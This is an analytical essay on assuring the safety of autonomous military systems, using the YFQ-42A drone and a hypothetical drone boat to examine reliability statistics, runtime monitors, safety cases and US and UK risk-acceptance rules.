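The YFQ-42A drone fighter shows how little can be concluded from a short flight record. In June 2026, General Atomics' president, David Alexander, said the aircraft had made roughly 43 flights with its new autopilot, according to Trimble. One had crashed because the autopilot miscalculated its weight and balance. If the 43 flights include the crash, the observed loss rate is about 2.3% per flight.

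The 95% interval around that figure runs from about 0.06% to 12%, or from one loss in about 1,700 flights to one in eight. At the lowest rate, there would have been a 2.5% chance of losing any aircraft in 43 flights, and at the highest, about the same chance of losing no more than one.

Even this wide interval is based on flights with two versions of the autopilot, because General Atomics changed the software before flights resumed on 21 May. The earlier flights are weak evidence about the corrected version. To show with 95% confidence that the corrected version loses fewer than one aircraft in 1,000 flights, the Air Force would need about 3,000 flights without a loss. The aircraft first flew in August 2025, and at the pace of its first ten months, 3,000 flights would take almost 60 years.

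Much of the statistical evidence will probably come from aircraft already in service, because a larger fleet will fly much more often. DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026) reports that a YFQ-42A fired a missile at a digital target in November. The Air Force wants more than 150 drone fighters by the end of the decade, split between the YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A. If 75 were YFQ-42As, each would have to fly 40 times to reach 3,000 flights.

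The 700,000 sorties on the company's older autopilot can't show how often the new one fails. If none of them ended in an autopilot failure (the company's president gave no figure), adding them to the 43 would lower the top of the interval from 12% to about 8 in a million. That reduction depends on the two autopilots failing at the same rate, but only the new one has to handle hard manoeuvres.

Littlewood and Strigini point out that engineers may have seen too few earlier products to judge the whole group, and that the new product may not belong to that group. They know of no convincing measure of similarity for software. For example, they ask whether building a system that lands an aircraft is similar to building one that controls it throughout the flight.

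A developer's general record adds a little evidence that a new system is safe. If a method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of success next time at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Eight good autopilots in a row would therefore give the ninth a 90% chance of being good, which is encouraging but far from proof that an aircraft is safe.

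### Predicting improvement with growth curves

Testing also improves the software because engineers correct the faults they find. A reliability growth curve shows how quickly failures are becoming rarer. The Department of Defense suggests plotting major failures, minor failures, losses of control and incorrect decisions over time, and using the trend to estimate when a system will be good enough.

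A common model is *N*(*t*) = *λt*^*β*, where *N* is the total number of failures after *t* hours. If *β* is below 1, failures become less frequent. The failure rate at time *t* is *λβt*^(*β*−1), and its inverse is the average time between failures. Suppose *λ* is 0.5 and *β* is 0.6 for the drone boat. After 1,000 hours, the testers will have seen about 32 failures, and the boat will fail about once every 53 hours.

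To reach 1,000 hours between failures, the programme would need about 1.6 million hours of testing, or 18 years with ten boats running day and night. Engineers would have corrected about 2,600 faults by then. Reliability improves quickly early on because the most frequent faults appear first, and removing each one makes a large difference. Later faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves reliability less.

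Littlewood and Strigini found the same pattern in test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total test time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite a study of some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

A growth curve's forecast is also too uncertain to give a manager a useful date for when the boat will be ready. With 32 failures, an engineer can narrow *β* only to between about 0.4 and 0.8. The boat will reach 1,000 hours between failures after about 68,000 hours of testing if *β* is 0.4, but after about 10 billion hours if it is 0.8.

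The model also assumes that conditions stay the same and that corrections work without introducing new faults. The Department of Defense warns against choosing an unsuitable model or ignoring its assumptions, and notes that most models don't account for changes in the environment. Live tests violate the first assumption because testers deliberately change the conditions. When the boats speed up from 3 to 18 metres per second and other vessels join them, failures will probably become more common even if the software is improving. If testers go back to calm, empty water, the curve will look better even if the software hasn't changed.

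Growth curves are still useful for noticing that progress has stalled. They track frequent, minor failures much better than they predict rare accidents, because a programme should have too few accidents to fit a curve to.

### The limits of testing

For the most demanding targets, no practical amount of testing is enough. The target for each critical system on a civil airliner is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. According to Littlewood and Strigini, that rate gives about a 10% chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, so the target isn't unreasonable.

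In their 1993 NASA paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system that fails on one ten-hour flight in a billion. Testers would wait an average of 10 billion hours to see one failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. Reliability growth curves didn't solve the problem. When Butler and Finelli fitted one to data from six programs, they calculated that finding the last fault that had to be removed would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

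Engineers might instead have several teams write the same program separately and let the versions vote, so that the others outvote one version's mistake. Suppose three versions run once a second and each fails once in a million runs. If their failures are unrelated, two will fail together about once in 90 million hours. If they tend to fail on the same inputs, two could fail together as often as once in 100 hours. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 separately written versions failed together much more often than chance would predict. Littlewood and Strigini accept that using different versions helps, but less than it would if the versions failed independently.

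The arithmetic in these papers is sound, but it doesn't rule out a target of 1 in 10,000 hours for the drone boat. Butler and Finelli class rates between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 million hours as moderate reliability, and testing can support claims at the easier end of that range. Littlewood and Strigini objected in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that readers had attributed a fixed numerical limit to their earlier paper. They say the limit depends on the system and on the evidence and money available.

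### Using what engineers already know

The calculations so far leave out evidence from the code reviews, proofs and simulations that came before the live tests. With Bayesian statistics, engineers can use that evidence to form an initial opinion about the failure rate, then update it as test results arrive. But the method normally requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody can honestly give an opinion that detailed.

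Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial prior belief about the failure rate. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies it to autonomous vehicles, starting from a belief such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Of all the prior distributions that fit this belief, the calculation uses the one that gives the most pessimistic result.

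For the drone boat, suppose the engineers have confidence *θ* that the accident rate is no more than 1 in 100,000 hours (*ε*), and want to show that it is no more than 1 in 10,000 (*p*). In the most pessimistic case, the rate is either exactly *ε* or just above *p*. After *T* hours without an accident, the confidence that the boat meets the target is then:

*θ*e^(−*εT*) / (*θ*e^(−*εT*) + (1 − *θ*)e^(−*pT*))

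This table shows how many accident-free hours it takes to reach 95%:

| Confidence before testing | Hours needed | Days for ten boats |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 32,700 | 136 |
| 80% | 17,300 | 72 |
| 90% | 8,300 | 35 |
| 95% | 0 | 0 |

Good earlier evidence can therefore save months. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise reports that high prior confidence could make the required amount of testing feasible for driverless cars. The danger is that the formula can't detect overconfidence. In the last row, engineers who are already 95% confident need no live tests, because they have assumed the conclusion.

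Littlewood and Strigini made a similar objection in 1993. In one of their examples, someone who wants to show a typical life of a million hours by testing for only 1,000 essentially has to believe in the million hours already. It would help if independent reviewers chose *θ* before the live tests start and recorded the evidence for their choice. The method's developers are still extending it, as in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), which covers cases where one test result makes the next more likely, and *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025).

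A programme can also put boats into service gradually and use each stage as evidence for the next. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity* calls this "confidence bootstrapping" and credits Peter Bishop and colleagues for the mathematics. A rough version needs only Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 formula, in which the chance of another *s* hours without a failure, after *t* hours without one, is *t*/(*t* + *s*). To have a 95% chance of getting through each stage, the programme can add only about 5% to its hours so far. Going from 1,000 hours to 30,000 would take about 66 stages, and the chance of getting through all of them without an accident would be only one in 30. Gradual deployment limits the harm at each stage, but the programme still needs good evidence from other sources to expect to complete every stage.

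### Testing only the dangerous moments

Most of a patrol is uneventful, so testers can save time by staging only the dangerous parts. Suppose the drone boat has a risky encounter, such as a kayak crossing ahead of it, once every 50 hours, or 600 times in 30,000 hours. Staging 600 encounters at ten minutes each would take 100 hours. If there were no accidents, testers could claim an accident rate below 1 in 200 per encounter, which is 1 in 10,000 per hour of patrol.

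This saves a great deal of time, but the claim depends on how often each kind of encounter happens. If one happens every 10 hours instead of every 50, the true limit is five times worse. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, doubt that statistical sampling can work for complex autonomous systems, because nobody is likely to know how often each combination of conditions occurs. An enemy makes these frequencies even harder to know by creating the encounters the boat handles worst.

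Tests that search for failures can give a misleading accident rate. In the drone boat's simulated search, 20 of the last 100 runs ended in a collision, but only about one in 500 of the original combinations caused one. An accident rate of 20% would be far too high. Testers who used the search to choose easy cases could get a rate that is too low.

Butler and Finelli thought that accelerated testing would help only with slow systems, since a flight computer handles at least ten inputs a second and is hard to run much faster. Computers have since become much faster and cheaper. By 2011, Littlewood and Strigini accepted that very long simulated tests were feasible, but questioned whether the results could be trusted. A million simulated hours are useful only if the simulator is realistic and the program that marks each run as a pass or a fail is correct.

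### Giving credit to a simple monitor

Testers can also divide the claim between the main software and the runtime monitor. Suppose the main software runs for 3,000 hours without endangering anyone, which supports a rate of less than one dangerous event per 1,000 hours. The monitor then takes over correctly in 300 staged emergencies, which supports a failure rate below 1 in 100. If the two fail independently, the boat has an accident less than once in 100,000 hours. Showing that rate by testing the whole boat would have taken 300,000 hours. Each part of the claim has 95% confidence, so the combined claim has at least 90%.

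The weak point is the assumption that the monitor and the main software fail independently. A heavy following sea could confuse the main software's camera and also make the boat slower to stop, so the monitor would be most likely to fail when the boat needed it. The 300 emergencies therefore have to include the conditions in which the main software does badly. An update to the main software may change those conditions, which is why *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* treats a fixed estimate of the safety subsystem's reliability as only a first approximation.

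Littlewood and Strigini (2011) suggested a better way to give credit to a monitor this simple. They treat proofs and careful design as evidence that a program may have no faults at all, rather than as evidence that it rarely fails. A monitor with no faults can't fail on hard cases, so engineers don't have to assume that its failures are unrelated to the main software's. If they are 99% sure that the monitor has no faults, the average accident rate is again about 1 in 100,000 hours.

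Credit for the monitor is the most promising shortcut for the drone boat, because the monitor is small enough to verify and doesn't change every two weeks. The credit applies only to hazards the monitor covers, and only while its sensors and brakes work. It doesn't apply to the choice of target.

The monitor's average also combines a 99% chance that it has no faults, and every boat is well protected, with a 1% chance that it has a fault, which every boat would share.

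### When every boat has the same fault

Suppose an unusual kind of fog defeats 1% of crews. If 200 crewed boats meet it, and each crew's performance is independent of the others', about two will fail. Now suppose that 200 drone boats run the same program, and there is a 1% chance that the program can't handle the fog. The average is still two failures, but the likely outcomes are very different:

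| | 200 independent crews | 200 copies of one program |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 2 | 2 |
| Chance that none fail | 13% | 99% |
| Chance that at least 20 fail | Less than one in a trillion | 1% |

A commander can keep a few boats in reserve to replace two that fail, but no reasonable reserve would replace 200. The drone boats will also appear to work perfectly almost every time, so a good record gives little warning of such a failure. Sparrow and colleagues expected machines with the same design and training to fail in the same ways, and warned that a whole force might fail at once. An enemy who discovers the condition that triggers the failure could create it on purpose, for example with smoke, and make a rare failure happen reliably.

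Real crews are less independent than the table assumes. They attend the same schools and follow the same doctrine, and the Patriot crews of 2003 had all learned to trust the same system. Shared software also has an advantage, since one correction can protect 200 boats overnight, while 200 crews might take months to learn the same lesson.

Running two different programs in the fleet would limit the damage from a shared fault, although the Knight and Leveson experiment suggests that some faults would appear in both. It would also double much of the assurance work. Installing each update on a few boats first takes less work. If 20 boats run the new version for a month while the other 180 keep the old one, many new faults will affect only a tenth of the fleet. This trial will not protect the fleet from a fault that was already in the old version or one that appears only in a rare kind of fog.

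### Safe compared with what

All these calculations need a target, and the most natural one is the performance of a trained crew. The Department of Defense recommends using human proficiency standards as a baseline for autonomous systems. It also describes certifying a system one task at a time, much as trainees qualify for harder work in steps. The drone boat might qualify for daylight patrols first and for work near ferries a year later.

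The department accepts that a suitable human standard may not exist and that some standards depend on an examiner's judgement. Software also needs a much longer test than a person does. An examiner who watches someone drive for an hour can assume that the candidate recognises a child in an unfamiliar coat, but software could pass the same test without that ability.

Comparing accident rates avoids this problem, but good human records set a high standard. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* uses a rate of 1 in 100 million miles for the average human driver. A driverless car would need about 300 million miles without a failure to match that with 95% confidence. In the earlier drone boat example, the captain's boat had one accident in 100,000 hours. Ten drone boats would need 3.4 years to match that rate.

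If nobody has measured the crew's record, the alternative is an absolute target. It should be based on the number of accidents people would tolerate across the whole fleet, because an hourly rate can make the risk sound smaller than it is. At 1 accident in 10,000 hours, 100 boats running 2,000 hours a year each would have about 20 accidents a year. For the fleet to have only a 10% chance of one accident in ten years, as in the airliner example, each boat would need a rate of 1 in 20 million hours. Ten boats would take almost 700 years to demonstrate that rate.

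Military programmes must also consider the risk of not fielding the system. Littlewood and Strigini observed that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because people need advanced technology to protect them from the enemy, even though simpler designs would better protect them from faults. After the YFQ-42A crash, Colonel Helfrich defended accepting more risk in testing, saying it allowed the Air Force to "accelerate the program towards fielding", according to Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight*.

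Suppose ambushes kill four sailors a year on crewed patrol boats that 100 drone boats could replace. If each drone boat accident killed one person, the drone fleet would be as deadly as the crewed one at 1 accident per 50,000 hours. Ten test boats would need about 20 months to demonstrate that rate, and roughly seven sailors would die in ambushes in that time. But if the true rate were 1 in 10,000, fielding the drone boats immediately would kill about 20 people a year.

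The risk of not fielding a system is a reason to accept less evidence of its safety, but it is also the easiest standard to abuse. The number of lives saved is usually a guess, often made by people who want the system, and better armour for the crewed boats might save as many. Fielding the system also shifts risk from sailors who accepted it to swimmers and ferry passengers who didn't. The crew's safety record is a better standard in a peacetime harbour. War strengthens the argument for fielding early, provided that the estimate of lives saved gets the same scrutiny as the accident rate.

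## Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable

When the drone boats finish testing, the programme has thousands of pages of proofs, simulation results and patrol logs. An official who did none of that work then has to decide whether the boats may go into service. Some risk, called residual risk, will remain after all safeguards. To accept it responsibly, she has to know how large it is and what could make the estimate wrong.

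### A safety case for the drone boat

The programme sets out its argument and evidence in a safety case. A short one for the boat's first patrols might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Within its operating limits, the boat hits a person less than once in 100,000 hours |
| Argument | The main software endangers someone less than once in 1,000 hours, and a separate monitor fails to stop the boat less than once in 100 emergencies |
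| Evidence | 3,000 hours of patrols with no dangerous event, 300 staged emergencies in which the monitor stopped the boat in time, and a proof of the monitor's switching program |
| Counter-evidence | One near miss that the testers left out of the count because salt had covered the camera, and a simulated collision that engineers have since corrected |
| Operating limits | Daylight, waves under half a metre, 8 metres per second, a buoyed area closed to swimmers and pleasure craft, two boats per supervisor, no ammunition |

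The programme's managers will be most tempted to leave the counter-evidence section blank, so a good reviewer reads it first. The near miss should count as a dangerous event because salt will cover the camera in service too. With one such event in 3,000 hours, the testers can claim only that the main software endangers someone less often than about once every 630 hours.

Next, the reviewer compares the patrols with the operating limits. Suppose the boat spent 2,400 of its 3,000 hours on flat water. Even with no dangerous event, the other 600 hours would support a rate of only 1 in 200 for patrols in waves. The programme can then collect more hours in waves or limit the boat to flat water.

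The most damaging objection is that the monitor may not be separate from the main software. The reviewer might trace the wiring and find that the monitor relies on the main software's detector to locate swimmers. The staged emergencies did not test what happens when the detector fails, because the testers created them by telling the main software to ignore a working detector. If the detector misses a swimmer, neither the main software nor the monitor will stop the boat. If only one dangerous event in ten begins this way, the boat will hit someone about once in 9,200 hours, which is 11 times as often as the claim allows. This calculation accepts the programme's original figure for the main software.

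The programme could give the monitor its own thermal camera and repeat the 300 emergencies with the main detector switched off. Or it could weaken its safety claim and ask the official to accept a larger risk. Both would be honest responses, unlike rewording the argument until the reviewer gives up.

Safety cases have failed badly when nobody challenged them. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, reported in 2009 that people had treated the aircraft's safety case as paperwork because they assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe. When the contractor handed over the safety case, about 40% of the hazards were still open and another 30% were unclassified.

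Nancy Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25 accidents, has argued that people whose job is to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, which is a weakness of the method. She would rather they looked for ways it could be unsafe. Reviewers can do some of this, provided they don't work for the programme manager and have enough time to trace the wiring.

### Clearing one task at a time

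The safety case covers only unarmed patrols by day. Under task-based certification, which the Department of Defense compares to the way trainees qualify, the boat earns each further task separately:

| Task | Main limits | Evidence needed first |
|---|---|---|
| Travel between the dock and the patrol area | Daylight, 3 metres per second, a guard boat alongside | Stops for dummies and moored boats, and tests of the engine lock |
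| Patrol the closed area | The limits in the safety case | The safety case, after the reviewer's corrections |
| Patrol at night | 5 metres per second | Measured detection distances in the dark, and new patrol hours at night |
| Work near ferries | Daylight, one boat per supervisor | Staged encounters with ferries and their wakes |
| Carry ammunition | A supervisor approves every shot | Attempts to defeat each safeguard in the firing circuit, and a weapon safety review |

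This approach puts the boat to use early and limits the harm it can do, but testers need to check each task in more detail than they would for a human trainee.

Combining tasks can also create new risks. The boat's clearance for night patrols and for work near ferries doesn't cover work near ferries at night, because a ferry's lights might hide a swimmer from the camera. Five tasks make ten pairs, and testing every pair is expensive. The programme should therefore forbid the pairs it doesn't need, and the monitor should enforce as many of those bans as it can.

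A drone boat's clearance covers one version of the software on one type of hull, whereas a coxswain keeps her qualification when she changes boats. A commander whose boats run different versions has to know what each one is cleared to do.

### Who accepts the risk in the United States

MIL-STD-882E sets its four levels of severity against the chance of an accident over the life of one item. Its appendix gives example figures:

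| Chance over one item's life | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (less than 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

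Under the department's acquisition rules, the level of risk determines who can accept it. A programme manager can accept medium and low risks. Serious risks go to the executive who oversees a group of programmes, and high risks go to the service's acquisition executive, who in the Navy is an assistant secretary. A representative of the future users must agree to any serious or high risk. These decisions must be made before anyone is exposed to the hazard, whether in live tests or in service.

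A drone boat that runs for 20,000 hours in its life has about an 18% chance of hitting someone, even if the original claim of 1 accident in 100,000 hours is correct. An accident that could kill counts as catastrophic, so the risk is classed as "high" and the assistant secretary has to decide whether to accept it. To lower the risk to "serious", the programme would need an accident rate below 1 in 20 million hours, which no practical test could demonstrate.

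An analyst could avoid needing the assistant secretary's approval by calculating the risk per four-hour patrol instead. The chance would then be 1 in 25,000, which falls in the "remote" row, and the risk would drop to "serious" even though the boat would be just as dangerous. A reviewer should therefore check the time period before anything else in the calculation.

US Navy weapons also go before the Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board, which the Navy set up after a fire on the carrier USS Forrestal killed 134 people in 1967. The board has a panel that examines software. It can find that a programme's evidence is inadequate, but an official in the acquisition chain still decides whether to accept the risk. That official is usually also responsible for the schedule and the budget. The user representative speaks for sailors, but nobody in the chain represents the swimmers.

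The chain is changing. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported in July that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered the creation of a "direct reporting portfolio manager" for unmanned systems. A programme that moves into this portfolio should establish in writing who now accepts its serious risks.

### Directive 3000.09 and its waiver

In the United States, autonomous weapon systems face another review. Three senior officials must approve such a system before formal development: the under secretaries of defense for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The system needs approval again before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of "urgent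 military need".

The directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a person in the loop, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out. It also exempts some systems, including certain supervised defences against incoming attacks.

These officials would probably never review the drone boat. Its gun fires only after the supervisor sends a firing message for a target she has approved, so the directive treats the boat as a semi-autonomous weapon, even though software makes all the routine safety decisions. If engineers added a mode that let the boat choose and attack targets after losing its radio link, the boat would need the review unless an exemption applied.

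The directive's testing rules are broader. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, systems must be robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. If a system's operating state changes, for example through machine learning, it must be tested and evaluated again. These requirements still apply when the senior review is waived, but the officials who would have carried out that review no longer check that the programme has met them.

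There is little public evidence on how well the senior review works. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through it (Breaking Defense, 2023). The outlet reasoned that either no programme had met the criteria or every programme that did had received a waiver. Human Rights Watch (2023) calls the waiver a significant loophole and criticises the department for keeping it when it revised the directive in 2023. That criticism seems fair for a waiver with no expiry date. A waiver limited to 90 days and a named operation would be much easier to defend.

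### What changed in 2026

The Congressional Research Service was still describing the 2023 edition of the directive in March 2026. Tan (2026) reports in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that by July the president had issued a memorandum ordering the department to review and update it within 90 days. The deadline was no later than 22 October, so a programme manager should check for a newer edition before relying on the 2023 rules.

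The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) lists several bills on the same subject that senators, mostly Democrats, introduced within a few weeks. Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would affect the drone boat most. With some exceptions, it would extend the senior review to semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to recommend or engage targets. Under the bill, an uncrewed weapon that loses communications could attack only targets that a person had already selected. The bill would also require continuous monitoring for changes in the design or surroundings that call for new tests.

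The Senate Armed Services Committee instead built on a bill by Jack Reed and Chris Coons and added large parts of another by Mark Kelly and Suhas Subramanyam. The annual defence bill it finished drafting on 10 June would write the directive's review process into law, set criteria for testing, and create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. In the same bill, the committee urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. In October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called for strong safeguards in the final version.

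That version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), came out on 8 December. Its part on research and testing has sections on operational autonomy requirements for unmanned surface vessels and on an alternative testing pathway for some programmes. No heading in that part mentions a general review of autonomous weapons, although the Senate's rules could be elsewhere in the 4,110-page bill. Smith (2026) reports in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* that neither chamber had passed the bill that evening and that the two seemed to be proceeding differently.

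### Duty holders in the United Kingdom

After the Nimrod review, the British armed forces began to make named commanders personally responsible for risks to life. These "duty holders" form a chain from the head of a service down to the officer who runs the activity. Each must be satisfied that the risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable, which means that any further reduction would cost far more than it was worth. A duty holder who isn't satisfied can stop the activity or pass the decision up the chain. A separate Defence Safety Authority can also order the activity to stop.

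The drone boat would face a different test under the British system. The UK's Health and Safety Executive normally sets the limit for a member of the public at a 1 in 10,000 risk of death per year. Suppose four boats run 2,000 hours a year each, kill one swimmer per 100,000 boat-hours, and share the harbour with 2,000 swimmers, some of whom ignore the buoys. The average swimmer's risk of being killed is then 1 in 25,000 per year. This is below the limit, but the duty holder would still have to consider whether a slower patrol or a better camera could reduce the risk at reasonable cost.

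The average can also hide a high risk to a few swimmers. If 20 people who regularly swim beside the patrol line bear half the risk, each has a 1 in 500 chance of dying in a year, 20 times the limit.

In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence added JSP 936, a policy covering AI from planning to disposal. It requires defence organisations to appoint a senior officer for responsible AI, and teams to assess ethical risks and refer the more serious ones upwards. The policy gives someone a clear duty to ask about training data, which a ship's commander may not know how to judge. It does not go as far as the separate "safe to operate itself safely" category that Spayne and colleagues proposed. The duty holder and the AI officer could also each assume that the other has checked the swimmer detector.

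The main advantage of the British arrangement is that the person who accepts the risk runs the operation instead of buying the equipment. But a commander may want the equipment as much as a buyer does. In November 2025, weeks after a minister had declared the Ajax armoured vehicle ready for service, about 30 soldiers developed symptoms from noise and vibration during an exercise, and the army paused its use. Soldiers had reported similar injuries years earlier. Evidently, naming a responsible person doesn't ensure that that person will hear about problems and change the decision because of them.

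### How review works in practice

*Artificial Intelligence*, published by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) on 14 October 2026, examines how the Department of Defense oversees its AI projects. It covers "Responsible AI", the department's approach to making AI safe and trustworthy, which is based on six tenets from a 2021 memo. GAO surveyed ten parts of the department and asked each about one project. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents.

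NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six of the ten had identified risks in using their project in an operational environment. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the tenets. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, while the other seven said someone would. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, noted that some projects were at an early stage and that the tenets come from a memo, which is weaker than a department instruction.

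As GAO said, ten projects out of at least 378 can't show how common these problems are. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) also reports that the survey ran from June to August 2025, before the department's newest strategy. And a team can ignore the tenets while following MIL-STD-882E carefully. The answers about monitoring are still worrying, because a team that expects to monitor its system should know who will do it.

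The staffing figures are stronger evidence, since they describe the whole department. In February 2026 the division responsible for Responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts, and officials thought it was unlikely to fill the rest. A council meant to resolve problems across the department didn't meet between late 2024 and August 2025, and officials in four of the ten components said collaboration could have helped with challenges they faced during that time. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan were unfinished. The department accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staff shortage, but had carried out neither by 22 October.

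The department's January 2026 strategy instead calls for an "AI-first" force and sets new timelines for development. In a speech that month, Hegseth said that the risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". He was objecting, reasonably, to committees that take months or years, but three people are unlikely to be causing the delays in 378 projects.

The department's independent testers have also lost staff. Congress created the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that someone outside the armed services would judge whether their weapons worked. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office from 94 people to 46 and ended its contractor support. He said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that the law didn't require and that slowed weapons delivery. He also said the cut would save more than $300 million a year. Reed, the senior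 Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the decision reckless.

The department's 2026 budget request then proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. The Senate committee's draft would make the same office responsible for checking that autonomous weapons work against enemies who adapt. Some of the office's old work may well have duplicated the services' own tests. But 46 people can't examine many neural networks, and nobody has published evidence that the services have taken over the work.

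GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) found a different problem in how the department uses testers. Leading companies involve testers early and test in repeated rounds, but the department's test policies for its two most expensive routes for buying weapons largely lacked these practices. GAO made 13 recommendations, of which the department accepted seven fully and five partly. All 13 were still open in March 2026, and some of the promised revisions are not due until the end of 2027 or January 2028.

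For the drone boat, involving testers early would mean including one when engineers decide where the monitor gets its swimmer positions. At that stage, changing the drawing takes an afternoon. If the reviewer finds the shared detector after 300 staged emergencies, the programme has to buy cameras and repeat the tests, and people will blame the review for the delay.

### After approval

An approval describes one version of a boat doing certain tasks in a certain harbour, and all of these will change. An update can cost a program much of the evidence behind it, so before the first patrol the programme should agree on how much testing each kind of change requires:

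| Change | Minimum work before patrols resume |
|---|---|
| A corrected chart | Check the new boundaries against the old ones, then one supervised patrol |
| A retrained swimmer detector | All image tests, the simulated encounters and a trial on a few boats |
| A new version of the monitor | New proofs, all 300 staged emergencies and a new acceptance of the risk |

Engineers should not be able to move a change to a less demanding row on their own authority. Otherwise they may soon classify the retraining of a detector as a "minor correction".

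Incident reports show whether the safety case is still true. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, directs developers to attach measurements to the claims in a safety case, so that a bad measurement reveals which claim has failed. For the drone boat, the most useful measurement is how often the monitor has to take over for a good reason. People should be able to report near misses without fear of punishment, and the reports should reach other companies' programmes. Other boat makers could have learned from a repository like the Senate committee's that a minimum-distance rule is dangerous under tow.

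The programme also needs to decide in advance when to withdraw the boats, because it will be hard to think clearly in the week after an accident. The four boats together run about 670 hours a month, and the safety case allows one dangerous event in 1,000 hours. At that rate, four necessary takeovers in a month should happen by chance only about once in 200 months, so that would be a sensible point to stop all four boats. Because every boat has the same software, a single injury should also stop them all until engineers know the cause.

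Withdrawing a whole fleet is disruptive. After a V-22 Osprey crash killed eight people off Japan in November 2023, the US military grounded all its Ospreys for about three months. The Navy used older C-2 transports, which it was about to retire, to keep supplying its carriers. A harbour commander needs a similar reserve, such as two crewed boats or an earlier software version that engineers have kept ready. Without one, she will be under great pressure to keep flawed boats on patrol.

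Missions tend to expand beyond the limits gradually. A commander might first extend a patrol by 20 minutes after sunset, then add a few hundred metres near the ferry route, and within six months the boats could be working near ferries in the dark. The monitor should enforce limits on place, speed and time so that extending them takes a deliberate act. But the system must also allow exceptions. Few lists of approved tasks for a patrol boat would include rescuing a helicopter crew, as the drone boat did in June 2026. A named officer could authorise one task for one day and record the reason. If she authorises the same exception every week, the boat needs clearance for a new task.

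### Fielding early or waiting for review

Hegseth is the most prominent advocate of fielding early, and the officials building his planned Autonomous Warfare Command are working to the same timetable. In a memo of 30 November 2026, they set a target of initial capability by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The best argument for their position is that delay also causes deaths. Sailors die on crewed boats during another year of tests, and nobody has to sign to accept that risk, whereas an assistant secretary has to sign to accept the risk that a drone boat hits a swimmer. An enemy also won't wait for the tests to finish, and some faults appear only in combat. Colonel Helfrich defends failure in tests on similar grounds.

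This side has good reason to be impatient with the department's record. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that major programmes now take over 12 years on average to deliver a capability. But the same assessment gives reason to doubt that skipping steps saves time. Of 40 programmes that entered a rapid route between 2018 and 2025, 18 did so with immature technology, which GAO concluded hindered delivery.

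Human Rights Watch, Reed and GAO all want stronger checks, though they disagree about the weapons. Human Rights Watch objects to the waiver, Reed wants the senior review required by law, and GAO mostly wants testers involved sooner. Their case is strong because an outsider has less reason to overestimate a weapon's benefits and is more likely to count the near miss with the salt-covered camera.

How long a review takes matters more than whether there is one. Suppose a review has a one-in-ten chance of finding a fault that would otherwise kill ten people before anyone corrected it. The review then saves one life on average. If the crewed boats stay in use during the review and four sailors die on them each year, as assumed earlier, a one-month delay leads to a third of a death on average, so the review is worth doing even in war. A one-year delay leads to four deaths, which is more than the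 review prevents. These figures are invented, but they suggest that cutting reviewers is a poor way to speed up fielding, since fewer people will either take longer or find less.

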